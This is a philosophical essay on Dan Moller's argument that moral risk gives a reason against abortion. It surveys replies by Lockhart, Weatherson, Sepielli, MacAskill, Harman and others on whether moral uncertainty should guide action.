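# Dan Moller's Moral-Risk Argument Against Abortion and the Debate Over Moral Hedging

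## The argument and its first step: how a careful person could be wrong about abortion

Arguments from moral risk are about how to act when one might be mistaken about right and wrong. They share the idea that if an act might be seriously wrong and a safe alternative is open, that counts against the act, even for someone who thinks it is probably fine. Dan Moller, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, applied this idea to abortion in *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011). He argued that people who have gone through the arguments against abortion and rejected them still have a moral reason to avoid it, because they may have rejected a good argument by mistake.

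Moller starts with a general case. Someone considering an act has heard an argument that it is wrong. She has thought about the argument responsibly and concluded that it fails, as does every other argument she knows against the act. Moller says her deliberation isn't over, though it is natural to think it is. Suppose she found the argument powerful and rejects it only because she thinks it contains one subtle fallacy. People often make mistakes about subtle fallacies, and if she has made one here, the act is seriously wrong. So she still has to consider how likely it is that she has misjudged the argument, and what she would be doing if she had.

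Philosophers describe her state of mind in terms of credence, which is how confident a person is that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two women may both believe that abortion is permissible, one with a credence of 0.99 and the other with a credence of 0.7, and the difference matters a good deal here. Their remaining doubt is moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which moral claims are true, as distinct from doubt about the facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know everything the money would do and still not know whether she has to give it away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. Moral risk is the chance that an act one thinks permissible is in fact wrong. Moral hedging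 is choosing an option because it is safer in case one's favoured moral view is false.

Moller's case for hedging has two stages. In the first, he tries to show that people are liable to make moral mistakes, including about the kind of arguments involved in the abortion debate. In the second, he looks for norms for how to act given that risk of error, working mainly from the invented cases of a medical-school dean and a woman deciding when to conceive. The second stage is needed because someone could admit that she might be wrong and still see no reason to do anything about it.

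Moller concludes that most people facing the choice have a pro tanto reason to avoid abortion, meaning one that has real weight but that other reasons can outweigh. He thinks this reason is probably not weak. He denies that it rules out abortion in general, and he doubts that it supports making abortion a crime. How much it weighs for a given woman depends on several factors, including how much of a burden it would be for her not to have the abortion.

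### Two earlier arguments from risk

The underlying dispute is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts how seventeenth-century Jansenist theologians forbade any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

The Catholic Church took the cautious position on abortion, most explicitly in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974). The Congregation wrote that even if one doubts whether the fetus is already a human person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to ..." It acknowledged that the mother's health, or even her life, might be at stake, but it did not weigh these against the risk, because it held that no such reason could give anyone the right to end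 another life.

Moller thinks this approach is mistaken about where the risk lies. It focuses on uncertainty about what the fetus is, but no fact about the fetus's nature would settle the moral question by itself (unless one builds the moral verdict into the description). Peter Singer and Michael Tooley have argued that being human is not enough for the full moral rights that psychologically complex persons have. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm have argued that killing the fetus could sometimes be permissible even if it had those rights. An argument from risk therefore has to cover the chance of error about moral principles as well as about the nature of the fetus.

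This is slightly unfair to the Congregation, which said in the same paragraph that when a person begins is a philosophical and moral question that biology cannot decide. But the Congregation expressed no doubt about what follows once a person exists, which is the point Thomson disputes. So the wider kind of doubt is still needed.

The other precursor is Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). According to Weatherson's (2002) review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, the book's main principle is that people should do whatever they are most confident is morally permissible. Outside exceptional cases, not having an abortion is almost certainly permissible, so Lockhart holds that rationality requires a woman with any doubt about whether abortion is permissible to decline it.

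Moller objects that Lockhart gets this result only by assuming that moral norms are the only norms that matter. The typical woman in this position thinks abortion is unlikely to be wrong, and she also has strong prudential reasons, based on her own interests, to go ahead. She can rationally grant that the moral reasons point against abortion but reply that they seem weak and her other reasons much stronger. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, makes a closely related point about any argument that recommends an option because it is certainly permissible. Someone who would gain from the riskier option has a reason to choose it, so the reasons hardly ever all favor the safe option. Moller's own position is roughly Lockhart's without the charge of irrationality, since he still holds that there is a moral reason against abortion.

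Raymond Pfeiffer had already criticized arguments of this type in a 1985 article, which PhilArchive lists among the references in *Abortion and Moral Risk*. According to its abstract, he examined three versions of the claim that abortion policy should protect the fetus because its status is uncertain, and found that each rested on an unfounded assumption about who bears the burden of proof. Moller's first stage can be read as an attempt to justify what those versions assumed, by showing in detail where a careful person might go wrong.

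### The Deprivation Argument and two ways to resist it

His test specimen is the Deprivation Argument, a version of one that Don Marquis published in 1989. It has two premises:

1. Killing someone is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a future of value, meaning all the goods the victim would otherwise have enjoyed.
2. Killing a fetus deprives it of a future of value, and the goods it loses are comparable to those that ordinary murder victims lose.

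If both are true, killing a fetus is deeply wrong. Moller asks the reader to assume that the argument seems to fail, and then looks at what a person has to believe to think it fails.

One can resist the argument by denying its second premise. A fetus can lose the goods of childhood only if it and the later child are the same individual. On psychological theories of personal identity, someone remains the same individual over time through overlapping chains of memories, intentions and the like. Few if any such chains connect a fetus to a child, particularly in the first trimester, when by Moller's figure nearly 90% of abortions take place. A bolder form of the objection is that the fetus is basically an organism and the child basically a psychological being, so they are two different things and an aborted fetus does not lose the child's future.

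Animalists disagree. They hold that people are human organisms, that each of us came into existence when the organism did, and that mental life is inessential to being the thing one is. Peter van Inwagen, one of the philosophers Moller cites for the view, calls his own capacity for thought "a rather superficial property." If animalists are right, the fetus probably is the same individual as the later child, and the second premise stands. (Even then there may be an exception for roughly the first two weeks, while the embryo can still split into twins and may not yet count as an organism.)

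Thomson raises the other objection, which is to the first premise. In her best-known example, kidnappers connect an innocent person to a stranger, a violinist who will die without the use of that person's body. Many people think the person may disconnect herself, because the violinist has no claim to her help. If pregnancy is like this, a woman may withdraw support from the fetus even though the fetus loses a valuable future.

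Moller draws on work by Peter Unger and others on what drives such reactions. People tend to give a helper a great deal of latitude to refuse when someone seems to have dragged the helper into a separate situation. They judge differently when they see helper and victim as members of one group in an emergency. Suppose you have put your life's savings into a Persian carpet, and in the middle of nowhere you meet a stranger bleeding to death who needs to ruin it to stanch the wound. Nearly everyone thinks you have to let him. So it isn't enough to say that pregnancy resembles a stranger's demand for aid. People accept some such demands and reject others, and one has to work out which sort pregnancy resembles. One also has to work out whether this grouping effect matters morally and, if it doesn't, whether people are wrong about the violinist or the carpet.

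Moller suggests that no one should be very confident about these questions. People who think about them change their minds and regard many intelligent colleagues as mistaken, and centuries of effort have not produced arguments good enough to end the dispute. That leaves a "non-negligible" chance of being wrong about the Deprivation Argument, though he gives no figure.

The Deprivation Argument fails if either objection works. Suppose a woman gives a credence of 0.6 to the identity objection and 0.6 to Thomson's, and treats the two as independent. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so she can be quite unsure about each objection and still be fairly confident that the argument is unsound. Further objections would lower that chance further. But the Deprivation Argument is only one of the arguments against abortion, and Moller acknowledges in a footnote that a full accounting would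 include the risk that any of the others succeeds. Even 0.16 is about one in six, which is hard to call negligible when the possible wrong is comparable to killing an innocent person.

### What kind of error, and how likely

Moller claims that abortion is the kind of subject people often get wrong. He explicitly rejects the argument that those who accept abortion should think again because clever people oppose it. On his account, neither the existence of arguments against abortion nor the fact that people disagree about it gives anyone a reason to change her view.

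Moller compares this to a husband who wants to stake everything on one company's stock, relying on intricate calculations about currencies and consumer demand. When his wife points to arguments that the stock will fall, he answers that his analysis refutes them, so the chance of error is too small to bother with. He may be right about the stock, but he has overlooked how easily calculations like his go wrong. He can admit this and still believe that the stock will rise, but his credence should not be close to certainty.

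This is closer to an appeal to disagreement than Moller makes it sound, since part of his evidence is how often we take other intelligent people to be mistaken. But he uses that as a track record for a type of reasoning, which is a weaker use than treating each opponent as a reason to be less confident. MacAskill and colleagues are less cautious. They argue that persistent disagreement among equally thoughtful people should itself lower one's confidence, and they cite psychological evidence that people are generally overconfident. In that research, subjects who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and subjects who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13% of the time. As they admit, nobody can score moral beliefs against known answers like this, so the extension to ethics is an inference from other fields, though it seems a reasonable one. Even without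 it, the first step has other support.

Moller also argues that people can make moral mistakes on this scale without being wrong about the facts. A woman could know all the biology and still be disastrously wrong about the ethics. His example is John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace," who captained a slave ship and later became an abolitionist. Newton was already a Christian when he traded in slaves. His diary from those years has dozens of pages confessing his personal sins but, according to the biographer Moller quotes, no sign that he thought slaving was one of them. He didn't later discover new facts, either. His abolitionist writing draws on cruelties, including rape, that he had known about first-hand all along. He later wrote that "custom, example, and interest had blinded my eyes."

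Newton shows that a person can have the facts and still be grotesquely wrong, but he is less useful as a model of the person Moller has in mind. By his own account, he failed because he was blind, not because he weighed a subtle case against slavery and misjudged it. The woman in Moller's argument has weighed the case carefully, so the husband with his spreadsheet is a better parallel, though custom and interest could also bias her in either direction.

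Some readers will object that there are no moral facts to be mistaken about. Moller replies that nearly all opponents of moral realism, the view that there are such facts, want to make sense of the ordinary experience of realising that one has acted badly, and that whatever they put in place of moral truth will also supply a substitute for moral risk. They might say, for instance, that a person makes a moral error when she acts against her own deepest values. Most people, whether or not they believe in moral facts, would be troubled to learn that they had been cruel by their own standards.

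That may be a little quick. Some expressivists think that moral attitudes are more like desires than beliefs, and Weatherson asks what it would be to have a desire-like attitude that eating meat is *more probably than not* permissible. MacAskill and colleagues also see a serious difficulty here, but they count it against expressivist theories. People plainly are morally uncertain, so a theory that cannot explain how this is possible is in trouble. If that is right, Moller can leave expressivists to solve the problem.

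### Why abortion became the test case

Philosophers were discussing abortion in these terms in the 1970s and 1980s, before there was much general literature on moral uncertainty. It has since become the example that most conspicuously divides them, because some see the result as a discovery and others see it as a warning. Lockhart endorses the result, writing in a passage quoted by MacAskill that not having an abortion is the reasonable choice in "the vast majority of situations." Moller accepts a weaker form of it.

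Weatherson observes that Lockhart's principle would also have people give up sirloin for tofu and write large cheques to famine relief, since nobody doubts that those things are permissible. The consequences, he says, are "so striking we might fear for its refutation by a quick modus tollens." Modus tollens means rejecting a rule because something it implies is false. Weatherson doesn't pursue this objection, and his main one concerns motivation.

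Alexander Guerrero's position is more mixed. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), he defends his own rule of caution: someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status is to blame if she kills it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. In the case of abortion, he prefers to ask whether the woman takes herself to have decisive moral reason to go ahead, and he thinks that in many real cases she reasonably could. He rejects an expected-value reading of "compels", which would multiply how bad each outcome would be by its probability, partly because of cases like that of a woman who gives even odds to the fetus having the status of a person. On that reading, she could almost never justify an abortion by pointing to her finances or life plans, because the wrong of killing a person would still be enormous when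 discounted by half.

Guerrero criticizes one way of hedging, but he hedges too, and his rule still condemns some abortions. He describes a woman ten weeks pregnant who has tried hard to decide whether the fetus has the moral status of an infant and cannot. She has no health worries, would give the child up for adoption, and wants the abortion only because pregnancy is mildly inconvenient. Guerrero thinks she is to blame if she has the abortion, but he also thinks such cases are a clear minority.

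Whether the abortion result discredits the rule behind it depends on how sure one was beforehand that ordinary abortions need no special justification. Someone surer of that than of any rule about moral risk can reject the rule by modus tollens. But the first stage of the argument challenges that confidence, and a person who has conceded a one-in-six chance of grave error is not well placed to take the permissibility of abortion as given. The inference works better against Lockhart, who holds that any doubt is enough to decide the matter, than against Moller, who concludes only that there is a reason against abortion.

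Moller began presenting the paper in 2003 and found "to his amazement" that audiences were consistently more receptive when his main example was vegetarianism than when it was abortion, where the hostility was "palpable." He suggests that the arguments may really differ, or that philosophy departments may lean too far to one side politically. For the second explanation, he points to a blog survey in which a large majority of readers placed themselves on the left. These are one speaker's impressions, and they can't show which explanation is right. But one relevant difference between the arguments is that giving up meat is a much smaller burden for most people than carrying a pregnancy to term, and on Moller's own account the burden of playing safe helps determine how much a moral risk should count.

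## The second step: whether a risk of wrongdoing is a reason not to act

A woman can admit that she has a one-in-six chance of being wrong about abortion and still see no reason to act on that risk. Moller attributes a view of this kind to Simon May, a philosopher who has written on abortion and political compromise. May accepts that people should have some doubt about their side of a reasonable controversy, because an opponent might always raise a consideration they have missed. But until an opponent does so, he says, the doubt is "normatively inert" and gives no one a reason to modify their position.

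Moller disagrees. Even if the doubt doesn't change her view of abortion, he thinks it can affect what she should do. (May was also writing about politics, where playing safe can impose large costs on other people.)

### Moller's middle position

Moller considers three views: that taking moral risks is always permissible, that it is never permissible, and that moral risk counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. He defends the third mainly by arguing against the other two.

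The view that one may never take a moral risk is easy to reject. It would require people to ruin their lives to avoid a tiny chance of a trivial wrong. It would also leave them with no permissible option when there are moral considerations against both acting and not acting.

Moller also argues against the opposite extreme, that a risk of wrongdoing is no reason not to act. He describes Frank, the dean of a large medical school, who has to choose between two research plans. They would achieve the same things, but plan A would involve slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure that plan B is permissible. Six think plan A is permissible too, and four think it would be a moral catastrophe. Frank trusts the committee and has no time to investigate for himself, but he chooses plan A. Moller thinks that someone who won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to avoid a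 large risk of terrible wrongdoing is hardly different from someone who doesn't care about morality.

Frank doesn't know what the moral considerations are, so Moller adds a case in which the agent does. Sally has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will be severely disabled, though with a life worth living. If she waits a month, she will have a healthy child. She reasons that conceiving now would harm nobody, since waiting would produce a different child and the disabled child would never exist. She knows that her choice would still be deeply wrong under some moral principles, but she thinks it slightly more likely that those principles are mistaken. She conceives now because it is a little more convenient.

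Moller asks readers to set aside whether Sally's act is wrong and consider whether one can criticize it from her own point of view. He thinks one can. This is hard to judge, though, because many readers will think she should wait, given the life her child would have, and it is unclear how much of their disapproval would remain if they were sure she was right about the ethics.

Moller also appeals to hindsight. Suppose you have an affair because you think only pleasure matters, and years later you come to value loyalty. You will regret the affair, and Moller says this shows that you were running a risk at the time, whether or not you could have noticed it. If we can foresee such regrets, we have a reason now to take the possible mistake seriously. This argument gives weaker support than the cases do, because you regret having done wrong, and you could regret that even if the risk of wrongdoing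 had never been a separate reason to abstain.

Moller acknowledges that the cases of Frank and Sally are also limited because he stipulates the burdens and the likelihoods. Frank faces about a 40% chance of catastrophe and could avoid it by doing some paperwork. Sally thinks it almost as likely as not that she is doing something deeply wrong, and she only has to wait a month to avoid the risk. One such case is enough to refute the view that moral risk never matters. But neither helps much in judging how much it matters when the chance of error is lower and avoiding the risk means carrying a pregnancy to term.

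MacAskill and colleagues give a simpler case. Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better according to one view she takes seriously and worse according to none, so they think it would be inappropriate for her to choose the foie gras, even if doing so is in fact permissible. The principle is easier to see here because Jane has no committee and gives up nothing by choosing the risotto. But her situation is also even less like that of most women considering abortion.

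### Weatherson and the "Might" Argument

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) defends the extreme view that Moller uses Frank and Sally to refute. A footnote grants that Moller's position is more moderate than the one Weatherson mainly attacks, but it also endorses the view that "it is always permissible to take moral risks." Weatherson is a normative externalist, who thinks that what a person should do does not depend on what she believes she should do.

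Weatherson admits that this view is not especially intuitive, and begins with three cases that seem to count against it. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is pretty sure it contains sweetener, but last week she had arsenic in a similar one. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and is almost certain that eating meat is permissible. Agnes is twelve weeks pregnant and wants an abortion. She has also studied the arguments and is almost certain that abortion is permissible. Weatherson stipulates that all three women's beliefs are true, so any of them could do wrong only by being reckless. He thinks that Carla does wrong if she uses the bottle, but that Martha and Agnes do nothing wrong.

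Someone who disagrees presumably accepts what he calls the "Might" Argument. For Agnes, it goes like this:

1. Having the abortion might be morally wrong.
2. Continuing the pregnancy is definitely permissible.
3. (Missing premise.)
4. So Agnes should not have the abortion.

The simplest candidate for the missing premise is a principle Weatherson calls ProbWrong, which states that if one option might be wrong and the other is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. Suppose someone is sure of ProbWrong, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and almost sure that eating meat is. If she knows all this about herself, she can deduce that eating meat is wrong. She should then be certain that it is wrong, which contradicts her being almost sure that it is permissible. So a self-aware believer in ProbWrong could never coherently be unsure whether a risky option was permissible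 when she had a safe alternative. Weatherson finds this absurd because these questions are hard and it is reasonable to be unsure about them.

This is a good objection to ProbWrong, but it doesn't apply to Moller's main claim, which is only that the chance that an act is wrong is a *reason* not to do it. There are often reasons against permissible acts, so Agnes can be certain that there is some reason not to have the abortion and still be fairly confident that it is permissible.

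But Moller is less careful about Frank's case, from which he concludes that moral risk sometimes makes an act impermissible. If Frank believed this, he could work out that plan A was impermissible and could no longer think it was probably fine.

One can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing two senses of "should", as MacAskill and colleagues do. In their example, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne (a human) and Charlotte (a chimpanzee). The whole vial would give Anne a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte a level of 100, and half each would give them both 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that Charlotte's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, because it achieves 49 instead of 50 if only Anne counts, and 98 instead of 100 if both do. But it looks like the sensible choice,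 since either alternative has an even chance of being extremely wrong. Susan can therefore know that splitting the drug is wrong on every view she takes seriously and still conclude that, given her uncertainty, she should do it. If Frank's choice is impermissible only in this uncertainty-sensitive sense, he can consistently think that plan A is probably permissible in the ordinary sense.

Weatherson knows that his opponents can replace ProbWrong with a subtler principle, such as Lockhart's claim that taking the risk is *irrational*. He declines to refute such principles one at a time, which he compares to a game of Whack-a-Mole. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli (2016) defends hedging but agrees that nobody can complete the "Might" Argument as it stands. Its premises state only whether the options might be wrong. To know what Agnes should do, we also need to know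 how wrong the abortion might be and what reasons she has for it. Moller asks for much the same information, so he can give up the "Might" Argument without losing anything.

### Bob, Bruce and the charge of fetishism

Weatherson's main argument is an analogy with people who are unsure what is good for them. Bob has a colleague who thinks that welfare consists entirely of personal love and the appreciation of beauty. Bob thinks this is probably false, and it is. Beautiful paintings leave him cold, so he walks home past a gallery he could easily have visited. Bruce would enjoy the gallery, but he would enjoy playing video games with his friends more. He worries a little that Mill was right to rank some pleasures above others, but he plays the games anyway. Weatherson thinks both men are rational. It is irrational to risk the things that actually make up your welfare, such as health and friendship,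 for no gain, but it doesn't follow that it is irrational to risk anything that might turn out to be part of your welfare.

If Bob has no reason to visit the gallery, and Agnes is like Bob, then Moller's weaker claim is false too. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the example is badly chosen, because Bob could be doing something more enjoyable than looking at art that bores him. They suppose instead that he has two equally long routes home, one of which passes some great architecture, and they think he should take that one, just in case. Readers who agree with Weatherson about the gallery may not be persuaded.

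Their other case is more persuasive. Charlie is fairly confident that only pleasant experience matters to his welfare. Someone offers to plug him into a machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant, but his friendships and achievements would all be illusions. Even if Charlie is right about welfare, plugging in seems too risky. Bob's case may be persuasive partly because he loses so little by missing one exhibition.

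Weatherson thinks the cases are alike in the motivation they require. Bruce could choose the gallery only out of concern for his welfare as such, whatever it turned out to be, and Weatherson finds that perverse. Martha can't refuse the steak for the cow's sake, because she doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and, by stipulation, doesn't have to. She would have to refuse it out of concern for morality as such. Michael Smith called such concern "a fetish or moral vice", because good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of others. Someone who dives into a river to save a child should do it for the child's sake rather than because it is right.

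Someone might answer that concern about right and wrong can be one motive among several. Weatherson replies, correctly, that other motives could then outweigh it, so the "Might" Argument would still fail. But Moller is arguing only for a consideration that others can outweigh. To refute him, Weatherson needs the stronger claim that right and wrong as such should not motivate us at all. He believes this, but he calls it "prima facie implausible" and says his defense of it is the least satisfying part of the paper. He has to say, for example, that people who make great sacrifices because something is right are really responding to whatever makes it right, even if they can't say what that is and would describe their motives differently.

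Sepielli doubts that hedgers have the motive Weatherson attributes to them. People drive to shops they think may be closed. Similarly, Martha could be moved a little by the cow's suffering if she gives some credence to the idea that it matters. Smith himself, in later work, says that a moral judgment moves a rational person in proportion to both its importance and her confidence in it. MacAskill and colleagues add that a good person can care both about the cow and about acting rightly. If she cared only about the things she already values, it is hard to see why learning she was wrong would lead her to care about anything new.

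Sepielli also asks what Weatherson would have an uncertain person do instead. If she ignores her doubts and just picks something, her motives look no better than the hedger's. And even if hedging involved an ugly motive, that would not show that hedging was wrong. We don't normally tell someone to avoid an otherwise advisable act just because she would do it for a bad reason.

Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, tries to answer the charge while keeping its underlying idea that an act deserves moral credit only if the agent responds to the reasons that justify it. She compares moral uncertainty to roadworks on the way to the grocery store. You may have reason to get the roadworks removed, but if you can't, you have reason to find another route. Similarly, if someone can't resolve their doubts about eating animals, abstaining may be the best available way to try to act permissibly,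 and then they do respond to a moral reason. Hicks admits that she hasn't fully defended the existence of such second-best reasons, and Weatherson would presumably deny that acting permissibly is the right aim. Hicks also notes that abortion may not offer a similar alternative, because a woman may think she risks acting wrongly whatever she does.

### Frank again, and what Weatherson concedes

Weatherson has a separate answer to the case of Frank. He points out that a dean has a duty to reflect his school's views and shouldn't ignore his advisory committee in any case. Also, unless the four dissenters are crazy, something about plan A must have worried them. If Frank doesn't know what it is, he is taking a factual risk, as Carla is. If he does know, choosing plan A to save paperwork shows a striking lack of character. To isolate moral risk, Weatherson imagines that Frank and the committee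 agree about everything the plans would do, and that the only objection to plan A is that it fails Kant's categorical imperative, a test Kant thought every permissible act must pass. Of the committee members, only the four dissenters are Kantians. Weatherson thinks that in this case their opinion shouldn't matter "one whit."

This considerably weakens Frank's case as an example, but it doesn't address Sally's case. She knows what will happen whichever month she chooses and is unsure only about the ethics. Weatherson would have to say that if she is right about the ethics, her doubts give her no reason to wait.

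Weatherson also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that a woman acts immorally if she has an abortion while believing that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and that there is a real chance that a fetus has one. Her doubt is about what the fetus is rather than about what is wrong, and part of Moller's argument concerns a similar doubt. Someone may be sure that it is wrong to take away a valuable future, and unsure only whether the fetus is the same individual as the later child. It is hard to see how Weatherson could accept the first doubt as relevant and dismiss the second. His objection applies more clearly to doubts about Thomson's violinist, which are about what people owe each other.

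He also accepts that the risk of being a coward or a free-rider can be a reason against an act, though often a weak one. Sepielli replies that people can also want to avoid the risk of severely wronging someone, and that this risk is much harder to outweigh than the risk of cowardice.

### Uncertainty about how to hedge

Defenders of hedging often say that "do the right thing" is no help to someone who doesn't know what the right thing is. Weatherson replies that their own rules have the same problem, because people can be unsure about those too. He imagines someone who divides her credence among three moral views, X, Y and Z. She has four options. Option A is right, but she thinks it is horrible, which leaves B, C and D. In the table, zero means an option is permissible on a given view, and a lower number means it is worse.

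| Option | X (credence 0.5) | Y (credence 0.1) | Z (credence 0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

Lockhart's rule favors B, which is most likely to be permissible. Sepielli has defended a rule that favors D, which has the highest expected value. (Weatherson prints −2 for D, but his figures give −1, which doesn't change the ranking.) She can't decide between the rules, so she avoids any option that either rule ranks last. That eliminates D and B, so she chooses C, which neither rule recommends. Weatherson concludes that every theory holds people to some standard they might sincerely reject, and that the standard should be about what is really valuable.

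MacAskill and colleagues answer that no human is uncertain at infinitely many levels. They suggest that an agent go up to the first level at which she has no doubts and follow the theory she accepts there. Someone could doubt that proposal too, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that even the advice to handle uncertainty however you like applies to people who reject it. Weatherson himself says something close to this. His example shows that no rule for hedging can depend entirely on what the agent believes, but moral risk could still be a reason, and Moller can claim that it is one without choosing between Lockhart's rule and Sepielli's.

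In *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), a dissertation that Moller supervised, Tarsney agrees that some principle must bind people whatever they believe. He thinks it is a principle of rationality, roughly that people should choose in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. He describes Simon, who believes he ought to fast in the desert but would much rather party in the city. If Simon parties, he can't justify it to himself, which Tarsney thinks makes him incoherent. On this view, a justified belief that you are morally required to do something gives you at least some reason to do it.

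Agnes, however, doesn't believe that she is required to continue her pregnancy; she only gives the idea some credence. To cover people like her, Tarsney argues by analogy with uncertainty about facts that partial beliefs also give reasons, which get stronger as the credence rises. Weatherson rejects this analogy between Carla and Agnes. Tarsney also limits his claim to what is rational, not what is right or virtuous. If he is correct, it could be irrational for Agnes to ignore her doubts, but it would take a further argument to show that they give her the *moral* reason Moller has in mind.

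## Harman's objection: a false moral view does not excuse

Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects hedging because of what it implies about blame, whereas Weatherson objects to the motive he thinks it requires. She begins with a case that makes hedging look sensible. B is 90% sure that an act is a minor moral duty and 10% sure that it is a grave wrong. It seems that B should hold back, much as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire she doesn't expect. Suppose B goes ahead, the act is in fact wrong, and a victim complains. If B replied, "I believed it was required," that would be a poor defense, because B knew the risk and took it for the sake of a minor duty.

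Harman calls the view behind this reasoning Uncertaintism. It holds that an agent's credences in moral claims help settle how she should act. "Should" has an objective and a subjective sense. Suppose Anne's husband is dying, and she gives him what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. She should not give it to him in the objective sense, which depends on what is really in the glass, but she should in the subjective sense, which depends on what she believes. The advice to B is subjective, since it depends on B's state of mind. Harman thinks it is also moral advice, not just advice about how B can get what he wants, because the case for caution seems equally good for Bill, who is like B but doesn't care about morality at all.

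### From certainty to blame

Harman connects subjective "should" to blame with a principle: a person is to blame for what she does only if she subjectively should not have done it. This explains why Anne is not to blame for the poisoning. (If she never looked at the bottle, she may be to blame for that.) But suppose someone has no moral doubts. If her credences settle how she should act, and she is certain that morality requires something monstrous, then she should do it, and by the same principle she is blameless. So Harman argues:

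1. Uncertaintism implies that certainty in a false moral view excuses those who act on it.
2. Certainty in a false moral view does not excuse them.
3. So Uncertaintism is false.

Harman supports the second premise with cases. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances depend on it. Gail belongs to a gang and believes she must avenge a dead member by killing someone from a neighboring gang who had nothing to do with the death. Both would be ashamed not to kill. Harman thinks they are clearly to blame, and that knowing they are killing innocent people is enough to make them so.

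Harman rejects the view that Max and Gail are to blame only for thinking carelessly about ethics. She argues that it understates their guilt, because it treats the killings as a side effect of sloppy thinking. They also may not have been careless, since they could have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the objections, and concluded that everyone else had fallen for a "wimpy" morality.

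Anne's innocence also doesn't show that moral mistakes excuse. She is blameless because she didn't know she was giving her husband poison, and we can explain that without assuming that poisoners are to blame only if they know poisoning is wrong. Harman holds that people are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about what actually matters, such as their victims' lives. She thinks that believing one ought to kill those victims is a way of caring too little about them, so she blames Max for his belief as well as for the killings.

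### Actualism and three versions of B

Harman's alternative is Actualism, the view that how a person should act, even subjectively, usually depends on her beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral view is actually true. Her own moral beliefs and credences are usually irrelevant, and matter only when they are evidence about the non-moral facts. Betsy, for example, doesn't know what a button does. An adviser whose sound moral views she shares tells her that pressing it is probably a minor duty, but that there is a 10% chance that it is gravely wrong. Betsy can infer that the button might kill or seriously injure someone, so she should not press it. An Actualist could say something similar about Frank, Moller's dean, if his committee's worry is evidence of what plan A would do.

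B's story leaves out what the act is, so an Actualist can't yet say what B should do. Harman fills in the story with three different people.

Barbara is a police officer and a bad shot who has promised her superior that she will practice today. She is 90% sure that the shooting range is empty, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets, and she would very likely hit a cleaner who was there. Everyone agrees that she shouldn't shoot. According to Actualists, this is because she might kill someone, and her belief that killing is wrong gives her no further reason not to shoot.

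Bernard is a slaveholder in the early 1800s who is 90% sure that he has a duty to beat slaves who disobey. He has heard some abolitionist speeches and gives 10% credence to the view that the beatings are deeply wrong. An Uncertaintist would tell him to stop, and he should. Harman suspects that cases like this make Uncertaintism attractive. But the Actualist explains why he should stop differently. Bernard knows that he is beating captive people who work without pay, and beating them is wrong whatever he thinks of abolitionism.

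Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure he ought to. But he has been listening to speeches about the proper place of women, and he now has 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. He has no new facts and knows that women aren't inherently worse drivers. If he weights each possible wrong by his credence in it, he should refuse if he thinks that teaching Sue, if it is wrong, is more than nine times as wrong as breaking his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her. If he refuses, Sue can reasonably resent it, even if she knows he was only being careful.

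Bob's case is the hardest of the three for hedgers. Barbara may be about to shoot someone, and Bernard's doubts happen to favor the right act. Bob's only reason for caution is his credence in a bad moral view, and most readers will think that Sue shouldn't lose her driving lessons because of it.

### What this would mean for abortion

Harman doesn't work out what Actualism implies for a woman considering abortion, but the application is fairly direct. If she knows the relevant facts about her pregnancy and her circumstances, she should act on the moral status the fetus actually has and what she actually owes it. If abortion is permissible, a one-in-six credence that it is gravely wrong gives her no reason to avoid it. If abortion is gravely wrong, she should not have one, and being certain that it is permissible would not excuse her.

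Actualism therefore doesn't favor either side. In an earlier paper, *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Harman assumes for the sake of example that yelling at women outside abortion clinics is wrong, and says that people who do so are to blame even if they sincerely think abortion is wrong. She adds in a footnote that if abortion is in fact wrong, a doctor who performs abortions believing they are permissible is also to blame.

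As with Weatherson's view, part of Moller's argument may survive. An Actualist has to take into account a woman's doubt about whether the fetus is the same individual as the later child, if that is a non-moral question.

### Does the argument reach Moller?

In two footnotes, Harman extends her argument to Lockhart, Guerrero and Moller. She reads Guerrero and Moller as holding that, at least where killing is involved, people should avoid an act they believe may well be wrong if they believe the alternative is definitely permissible. She thinks all three are committed to telling someone who holds a false moral view to act on it, though she allows that they may not accept this.

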